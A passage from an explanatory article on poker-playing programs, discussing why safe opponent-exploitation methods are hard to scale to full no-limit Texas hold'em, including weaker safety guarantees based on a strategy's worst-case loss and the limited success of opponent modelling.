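These methods are harder to use in full-size poker. StratFormer learned from exact best responses, which are infeasible to compute in Texas hold'em. Murgoci and colleagues expect that writing a good set of flawed opponents would also be harder for that game. Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods need at least one exact equilibrium strategy, but the best no-limit programs have only approximations.

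Jeary and Turrini propose a weaker guarantee for such programs. The player must expect to earn at least what its usual strategy would earn against the opponent that does best against it, rather than the value of the game. For example, if that strategy could lose an average of 0.1 big blinds per hand, the player may exploit others as long as it never risks an average loss of more than 0.1. This works with any starting strategy, but a very exploitable strategy gets a very weak guarantee. The player also has to know how much its usual strategy could lose, and in no-limit hold'em researchers usually have only a lower bound on that loss.

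Johanson and colleagues' experiments used full-size limit hold'em, but they had millions of hands from each opponent before they calculated a response. A program that plays an unfamiliar opponent for a few thousand hands has far less data. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) found that most earlier methods achieved either safety or exploitation that still works when the model of the opponent is wrong, but not both. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls the success of opponent modelling in games with hidden information "quite limited" so far. The large gains of 2026 came in games with three and six cards.
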